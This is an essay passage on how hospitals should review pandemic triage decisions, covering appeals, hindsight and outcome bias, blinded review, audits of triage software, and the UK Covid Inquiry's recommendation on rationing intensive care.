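A hospital can keep good records of its triage decisions and still never review them. When a surge ends, staff are exhausted, postponed operations fill the calendar, and managers have little to gain from reopening decisions after which patients died. A hospital that intends to review its triage should therefore commit to doing so, and name the reviewers, before an emergency begins.

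### Why a review is owed

Public authorities usually have to hear people before deciding against them, but courts allow exceptions when there is no time. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court allowed inspectors to seize poultry they thought was rotten without first hearing the owner, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. Similarly, a triage officer may have no time to hear objections or give full reasons during an emergency, but still owes both once there is time. The comparison is imperfect because a merchant can be compensated for his poultry, while a patient who was refused a ventilator may have died. In that case, the hospital has to give its reasons to the family.

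A review can also help patients in the next wave. At the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Birmingham, clinicians studied patients admitted up to the end of April 2020 and found that Asian patients were more likely to arrive with severe symptoms. Simon Ball, the trust's former chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that staff then monitored these patients more closely and asked sooner whether they needed intensive care. The finding came before the unit was at its fullest, in January 2021. That study concerned ordinary care, not rationing. Researchers did not publish the faults they found in New York's ventilator protocol until 2023, too late to help any patient in the first waves.

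Fairness between patients is another reason for review. An officer sees only the cases on her own shift, so she cannot tell whether a colleague treats similar patients differently. Suppose the night officer draws lots between tied patients, while the day officer gives the ventilator to the younger one. Each decision might look reasonable alone, so someone has to compare them to find the inconsistency. Han and Koch explain that New York wanted its protocol applied statewide, partly to reduce differences in access between hospitals. Checking whether it had reduced them would require a review covering many hospitals.

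Clinicians need a fair judgement too, because others will judge them anyway. The grand jury that declined to indict Anna Pou after Hurricane Katrina gave no reasons. Legal immunity would have stopped most claims, but it could not have established whether she had acted reasonably. Reviewers can state explicitly that a decision was reasonable, which may matter a great deal to an officer who is still troubled by it.

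### Defensive decisions, hindsight and cost

One objection to review is that an officer who expects it will choose whatever is easiest to defend. That usually means accepting the machine's ranking, because she can then point to the software if the decision is questioned. Reviewing only overrides would make this worse, so reviewers should also examine cases in which she agreed with the machine. Some defensiveness would remain, but part of it would help patients, for example when an officer telephones the laboratory because someone may later ask whether she did.

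Doctors also fear that reviewers who know a patient died will find fault with almost any decision that came before. The experiments described below show that this fear is well founded. Hospitals can hide outcomes from reviewers and reserve discipline for recklessness or dishonesty, but they cannot promise that a court or professional regulator will do the same.

The staff time needed for review is easier to estimate. In the simulation of New York's protocol, 164 patients lost or were denied a ventilator. If two reviewers spent half an hour each on every case, the review would take 164 hours, or about four weeks for one full-time employee. Paying for that time would be a small expense compared with the cost of an intensive-care unit, but the time would be hard to spare in the middle of a surge. A hospital could secure the records at once, check a few cases each day for urgent faults, and leave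 the full review until staff had rested.

Some relatives may not want to learn that a doctor gave priority to another patient, so the hospital should offer an explanation without forcing it on them. Even if the choice was justified, the hospital may still owe them an honest explanation as part of the moral remainder discussed earlier.

### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a widely used standard for judging whether rationing is fair. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), they asked how American health insurers could legitimately refuse to pay for treatment when reasonable people disagree about the principles involved. Their answer, which they called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

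- Publicity: the public can see the decision and the reasons for it.
- Relevance: fair-minded people can accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' varied needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

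A hospital can largely meet the first two conditions before an emergency by publishing its protocol and the reasons for each criterion. It can hear few appeals during a surge, so much of the third condition depends on a later review with the power to change the protocol. The fourth requires someone who can demand the records and act if the hospital does nothing. The American state guidelines that Piscitello and colleagues examined lacked a plan for such oversight by the state.

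The relevance condition is the weakest part of the standard, since people who disagree about a criterion may also disagree about who is being fair-minded. German intensive-care doctors considered frailty relevant to a patient's chance of survival, while disabled complainants thought it let prejudice into the decision. Daniels and Sabin's conditions would require both sides to state their reasons in public, but somebody would still have to choose between them. A hospital could also follow the whole procedure and still adopt a bad rule, so reviewers have to examine the rule's results as well as how the hospital adopted it.

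### New York's hybrid of appeals and reviews

Under New York's 2015 guidelines, patients or their representatives can appeal during the emergency only on procedural grounds, for example that the triage officer decided without considering all the required clinical criteria. A family that thinks the protocol itself is wrong has to wait for a later revision. A committee also periodically reviews all triage decisions to check that staff are applying the protocol correctly and consistently.

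Suppose patient B's doctor complains that the software counted B's missing bilirubin result as normal. An officer can check that in minutes and correct the score before anyone gets the ventilator. But if patient A's family argues that saving the most lives is the wrong aim, no committee could settle that the same night.

The main argument for this limit is that an appeal over a ventilator affects someone who is not taking part. While a committee hears one patient's case, another is waiting, and that patient's family may not know about the hearing. The number of appeals could also be a problem. If every patient affected on the worst day of the New York simulation had appealed, the 29 half-hour hearings would have taken more than 14 hours.

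Still, a purely procedural appeal is of little use to a family that does not know the procedure or the patient's score. Staff would have to tell the family both, in plain language and without being asked. Limiting appeals to procedure can also exclude serious mistakes, because an officer might consider every required criterion and badly misjudge one of them.

The University of Pittsburgh's 2020 policy treats appeals against refusal and withdrawal differently. A patient refused a ventilator at the start can appeal only over an error in calculating the triage score or using a tiebreaker. A patient who faces losing a ventilator gets a fuller appeal, decided by a committee independent of the triage officer and the treating doctors. This seems a sensible use of limited time, because withdrawal depends more on clinical judgement and the patient is already on the ventilator while the committee deliberates.

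Periodic review can catch faults that no single appeal would reveal. One missing blood test looks like an accident, but a reviewer who reads 40 charts may find that the software always assumes an organ is healthy when its test is missing. The time between reviews should be specified, though. The simulated crisis in New York lasted about 15 days, so a committee that met monthly would probably have found the fault after the last ventilator had been reassigned.

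### Judging a decision when the ending is known

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. Participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know how it ended gave the British about a 34% chance of winning, while those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57%. People who were told of a different ending rated that one more likely instead. The bias persisted in later experiments in which Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Telling reviewers to ignore a patient's death is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this bias.

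Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out, can happen even when everyone knows the original odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart disease could expect to live to 65 without surgery or to 70 with it, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better if told that the man had survived than if told that he had died, though the doctor had the same facts either way. When asked, participants agreed that the outcome should not affect such ratings.

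The operation was a reasonable gamble. If the 92% who survived it lived another 15 years, patients who chose surgery would live 13.8 more years on average, compared with ten without it. About one patient in 12 would die on the operating table after the same reasonable decision.

Medical training does not remove the bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge cases of patients who had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was either temporary or permanent. Making the harm permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

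These experiments used written cases, and the effect may be less predictable in triage, because a refused patient's death can influence reviewers in either direction. The family may see the death as proof that the refusal was wrong, while the hospital may see it as proof that the patient could not have survived, although nobody knows how he would have fared with a ventilator.

### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

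Reviewers can avoid much of this bias if they first see only what the officer could have known. Someone outside the panel removes the patients' names, later test results and outcomes from the records. If the officer chose between two patients, that person also hides which one received the ventilator. Patients refused a ventilator usually die, so a reviewer who knows who was refused can guess the outcome.

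Each reviewer then writes down which patient should have gone first, how sure they are, and each patient's estimated chance of survival. The machine's ranking should stay hidden at this stage, or the reviewers may follow it as a tired officer might. Next they see the ranking and judge whether it was reasonable for the officer to accept or reject it with the time and information she had. She may have acted reasonably even if the reviewers, with more time and no interruptions, would have chosen differently.

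The reviewers learn what happened only after recording these answers. If they want to change an answer, they should add the new one and keep the original, as officers do with their own records. Reviewers can also list reasons the case might have ended differently. *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Faust and colleagues, 1988) found that a similar exercise reduced the bias among neuropsychologists.

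A hospital that reviews decisions only after a complaint will mostly examine deaths and cases where the family was most able to complain. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions, plus any case in which the officer asked for a review, would avoid this.

Blinding will never be complete, because local doctors may recognise a patient and everyone knows how the pandemic unfolded. Reviewers from another region can help with the first problem. The panel judging an officer's conduct doesn't need to know the outcomes, but they should be available to a separate team that judges whether the protocol saved lives.

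### Replaying the decision

Before replaying a decision, investigators have to establish what was known at the time. They collect the decision record, the software log, the bed count and staff messages, then arrange them by when each item became available. They cannot fault a decision made at 02:52 for ignoring a laboratory result that arrived at 04:00. Staff should give their accounts early and separately, before they talk to each other and settle on a shared version.

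Next, the investigators run the saved inputs through the same version of the tool with the same settings. For patients A and B, the tool should again rate both red and recommend drawing lots. If it does not, the log may be wrong, or somebody may have changed a setting. If the tool is a language model, its answers can vary, so the investigators should repeat the run perhaps 100 times and report how often each answer appears.

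The team then corrects one input at a time. Suppose B's late bilirubin result adds 1 point, which moves B to yellow. Then the software's treatment of the missing test produced the wrong recommendation, and the officer was right to override it, though her estimate of 3 points was too high. The software's error harmed nobody this time, but it still belongs in the review because another officer might have drawn lots.

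The review should then compare followed and overridden advice. In a hypothetical hospital, officers received 200 recommendations, followed 160 and overrode 40. Reviewers examine all 40 overrides and a random 40 of the followed recommendations. They judge that ten overrides replaced good advice with a worse choice, and that four of the sampled recommendations that officers followed were wrong, which suggests about 16 among all 160. Accepting bad advice would therefore have caused more errors than rejecting good advice, but a manager who looked only at overrides would have concluded that staff needed to trust the machine more.

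Reviewers also need to check error rates by age, sex, race, disability and language. Suppose they find that the tool ranked 3 of 20 disabled patients (15%) and 10 of 144 other patients (7%) too low. The gap is worrying, but with so few patients it could easily be due to chance, so hospitals would have to combine their results. Deaths among refused patients cannot show whether the tool was accurate, because reviewers can't observe which of those patients would have survived with treatment (the selective labels problem). Outcomes among treated patients near the cut-off are more informative.

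A review that begins with the hospital's triage log will also miss everyone who never reached the triage officer, such as patients an ambulance crew left at home. To include them, investigators would have to start from emergency calls and trace what happened after each one.

Finally, the reviewers classify the faults they have found.

| Fault | Question for the reviewers | Example | Who should correct it |
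|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Would most officers with the same information, time and training have acted differently? | The officer noticed another patient's blood tests and approved the ranking anyway | The hospital, or a regulator in serious cases |
| Protocol | Did staff apply the rule correctly but get a result that defeated its aim? | Patients recovering slowly from Covid lost their ventilators | The authority that wrote the rule |
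| Tool | Did the software depart from the rule or handle data badly? | A missing test counted as a healthy organ | The developer and the hospital |
| Supply | Could better stocks, staffing or transfers have avoided the choice? | New ventilators stood in a storeroom | The hospital or the government |

Several faults may contribute to one death. An officer may miss an error because the hospital gave her only four minutes and the screen didn't show that a test was missing. The next hospital may also have had a free bed that nobody had reported. Reviewers who stop at the first human mistake would recommend retraining the officer and leave the other faults in place. Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake and blame "the system" when an officer saw the error and did nothing.

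### Which kind of review?

| Kind of review | What it can establish | What it often misses | Whom it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential hospital review | what staff knew, doubted and got wrong | faults of senior managers and of other hospitals | staff and future patients |
| After-action report | failures of planning, supply and communication | whether staff ranked a particular patient fairly | agencies preparing for the next emergency |
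| Court case | what happened to one patient, using sworn evidence | cases that nobody brings, and patterns across cases | the people in dispute |
| Public inquiry | how ministers, national bodies and hospitals acted together | most individual decisions | the public, including bereaved families |

Staff are most likely to admit doubts and mistakes in a confidential review, but a hospital can also use confidentiality to protect itself. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined how an English hospital responded to concerns about Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of crimes against babies in its care. The case did not involve triage, but the inquiry's findings on openness apply more widely. According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, the inquiry found that parents learned of a review and of higher death rates from the press. It also found that the health service had treated its duty of candour, the duty to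 be open with patients and families after something goes wrong, as "a defensive mechanism". Hospitals should therefore separate the facts, which families need, from the opinions that staff give in confidence.

An after-action report compares what an agency planned with what happened, and recommends changes. It can appear quickly if the agency publishes it, but the British government did not officially publish its report on Cygnus, a large pandemic exercise held in 2016, until October 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* now calls for reports on emergency exercises within three months and action plans within six. Those deadlines apply to exercises, but it seems reasonable to expect reports on real shortages at least as quickly.

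A court can compel testimony and give one family a remedy, but many cases, like the civil suit over Memorial Medical Center, settle without a judgment on who was at fault. Public inquiries in Britain can also compel witnesses and documents and trace responsibility up to ministers, but under the Inquiries Act 2005 they cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. They are also slow. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on healthcare six years after the first wave.

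Dan Hanfling's proposal for a federal team modelled on air-crash investigators would combine some of these advantages. The US air-crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, publishes its findings, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can still use the underlying facts. A disaster team with similar rules could speak frankly about causes without taking away a family's right to sue. It would still have to choose which decisions to examine, because a pandemic involves far more of them than a plane crash does.

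### The points tool that Britain never issued

In March 2020, senior clinicians working at short notice for NHS England drafted a tool for rationing intensive care. Newspapers reported on a version of it that April, but the public got a fuller account only in November 2024, when Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director, answered questions about it at the Covid inquiry. BBC News' *Covid inquiry told top NHS doctor was terrified* reports that the tool gave patients points for age, frailty and underlying illness, and that if services were overwhelmed, those with more than eight points were not to be admitted to intensive care.

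A patient aged 70 to 75 started with four points and one over 80 with six. An 82-year-old would have needed only three more points, from frailty and conditions such as diabetes or heart disease, to be excluded. A person with less than six months to live got nine points automatically. New York's protocol gives no points for age.

Officials stopped work on the tool on 28 March, when it became clear that the first wave was nearing its peak and the health service would not run out of capacity. Powis told the Inquiry that the tool was bound to be controversial and that patients and the public had not had a chance to discuss it. He also feared that doctors might use the score in place of their own judgement. He advised never again developing such a tool during a pandemic. He wanted the discussion to take place in normal times, led by society rather than the government or the medical profession.

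He was right about the timing. The draft did not meaningfully meet any of Daniels and Sabin's conditions. The public had not seen or accepted its reasons, and there was no settled way to challenge or enforce it. But stopping the work did not guarantee that nobody would ration care. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its *Module 3 Report* that clinicians had worried about the lack of guidance on choosing between patients, and that some people were not admitted to intensive care despite their poor condition.

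Evidence from Birmingham shows how hard it would be to review such decisions without a national framework. The Queen Elizabeth Hospital had 67 funded intensive-care beds before the pandemic and 142 in January 2021. According to Ball, it ran at 206% of capacity in the second wave without changing its admission criteria, although staff shortages led to deficiencies in care and delayed transfers from the wards. He said the hospital came close to the limit where it would have had to reconsider those criteria, but it was "difficult to know exactly where that limit was". If the limit is unknown, reviewers cannot easily tell whether a doctor refused a patient for medical reasons or because beds were short.

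Ball also said that leaders were careful not to discuss rationing too early because talking about new criteria might change how staff treated patients before any change was necessary. Public triggers, agreed in advance, would reduce this danger by making clear when the usual rules still apply.

Researchers could still test the British tool by applying it to the records of patients who received intensive care in 2020, as Walsh and colleagues did with New York's rules. They would first have to establish which draft they had, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists its copy, *Covid-19 Decision Support Tool*, as undated.

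### Recommendation 7 and the government's response

The Inquiry's report of 19 March 2026 took up much of Powis's advice. Recommendation 7, set out in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations*, calls for a UK-wide framework for allocating adult intensive care if it becomes saturated in a pandemic. The four governments would have to:

- consult the public widely, and work with experts in healthcare, law and ethics and with professional regulators
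- set clear triggers for using the framework, based partly on a UK-wide measure of strain on critical care
- establish clinicians' legal and professional duties and explain them in guidance
- review the framework regularly against current patient data during a pandemic
- evaluate any use of it and report on that use publicly

They would also test the framework in pandemic exercises. Reviewing it during a pandemic could help patients in the next wave, and the public evaluation would show what happened to those already affected.

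The recommendation does not specify who should carry out the evaluation, how soon the report should appear, or whether families would receive an account of individual decisions. If the governments evaluated their own framework, they might examine doctors' choices more closely than their own decisions about how many beds to fund. An independent evaluator with access to records of both would be more credible. The recommendation also does not mention software. If hospitals used a tool to apply the framework, the evaluator would need the tool's saved versions, inputs and outputs as well as the patients' charts.

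The Inquiry asked for a plan and timeline within six months, by 19 September 2026. Five days before that deadline, the Department of Health and Social Care and the Cabinet Office published the *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), which covers all ten recommendations and the government's further actions. The framework also needs the agreement of the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, to which the Inquiry addressed the same recommendation.

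An inquiry cannot force ministers to follow its recommendations. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* explains that in January 2025 the government refused to abolish the system in which one department leads the response to an emergency, although the Covid Inquiry had found that system unsuitable for emergencies affecting the whole country. The Thirlwall Inquiry reviewed three decades of health service inquiries and found that most of their recommendations had not been implemented and that nobody had an effective way to track or enforce them.

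The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) introduced a public dashboard of the government's progress. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice has built its own tracker because past experience suggests that ministers face too little pressure to follow through, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker (Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice)*. The families' tracker is a useful check on the government, which would otherwise be assessing its own progress. For Recommendation 7, both should show whether a framework exists, whether hospitals have practised using it, whether an independent evaluator has agreed to assess it, and whether the plan already includes the records that evaluator would need.
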